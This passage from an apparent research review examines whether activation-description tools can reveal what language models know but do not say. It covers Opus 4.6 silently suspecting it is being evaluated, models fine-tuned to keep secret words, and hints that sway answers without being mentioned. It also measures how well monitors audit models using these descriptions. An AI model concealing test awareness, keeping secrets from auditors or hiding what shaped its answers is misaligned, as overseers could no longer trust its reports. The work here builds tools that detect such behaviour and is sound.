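NLA descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 descriptions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. For ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. However, evaluation prompts look like tests, so a verbalizer that recovered some of the text could guess that it came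 from one. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but this also changed the text, so it doesn't rule out that explanation.

### Knowledge that a model can't or won't state

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3 8B doesn't reveal when asked. They chose the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Such facts help predict the next word, but an assistant may never have learned to report them. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text.

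Simple text inversion can't explain this, because a partial copy of the text should be less useful than the text itself. The verbalizer might still have recovered a few telling phrases and inferred the writer's native language from them, so the result doesn't establish that Qwen had already inferred it. The result also depends on Qwen's limited ability to identify the language from text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

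Across 12 training runs, scores on the period of books and on the methods behind maths answers rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Information useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, and longer training can remove it from the description.

Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions would let a monitor tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. For conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that each changed one or two claims. For example, a story about "reality-shifting" might become one about time travel. A second model, acting as the monitor, then chose the account that best matched the NLA description. Some rivals sounded wrong on their own, so Denamganaï set a floor by repeating the test with descriptions of a different conversation.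 The gain, calculated like PGR, is the share of the gap between this floor and a perfect score of 1 that the correct descriptions closed. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma it was about 25%. When the monitor read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, with a score of 0.857, but they had lost most of the detail. An auditor who has the transcript should check facts about the conversation against it, and use a description only for what the transcript leaves out.

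### Same words, different activations

The best evidence that a report comes from the activations is that it changes when they change, even though the words stay the same. Jakkli and colleagues added a very weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations. The oracle detected it before the text visibly changed, while a language model that read the same output did not. Bersia and Gaintseva had their secret-keeping models process identical neutral replies, such as "I understand." The oracle trained on the original Qwen still recovered many of the secret words from the models that normally gave hints. Neither the reply nor the oracle's general knowledge could have revealed which word belonged to which model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also couldn't have guessed the facts in invented biographies, although they recovered only a small share of them.

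For NLAs, the nearest equivalent is an experiment on evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, without changing the prompts. The share of transcripts they flagged rose and fell accordingly, even on exams where the model never mentioned a test. The push may also have changed the model's replies, so this control is less strict than keeping the text identical.

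The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA description mentioned a rabbit, which the model had not yet written. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". This shows that the reconstructor can produce directions that affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had read a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote that word whatever the model was planning.

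In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular word. But the reward was written in the prompt, so text inversion could have recovered it.

Many of these successes involve a signal that researchers added or trained into the model. Jakkli and colleagues point to work suggesting that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may act like adding a strong, constant direction to its activations, which would make the secret unusually easy to read. They therefore tested a more natural difference by giving Qwen complete problems and versions with a key fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted the same neutral phrases into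 its reasoning on both. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. Without a probe on those activations, it is unclear whether they contained any difference to read.

Denamganaï did run a probe, to test whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï asked again without the hint to see whether they would have given the same answer anyway. On one set of questions, a linear probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and monitors that read them did little better than their floors. An activation oracle did no better, but it was only told to "Describe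 this text", and a direct question about the hint might have worked. Denamganaï also read the descriptions at only one position, just before the answer, where the probe worked best on Qwen.
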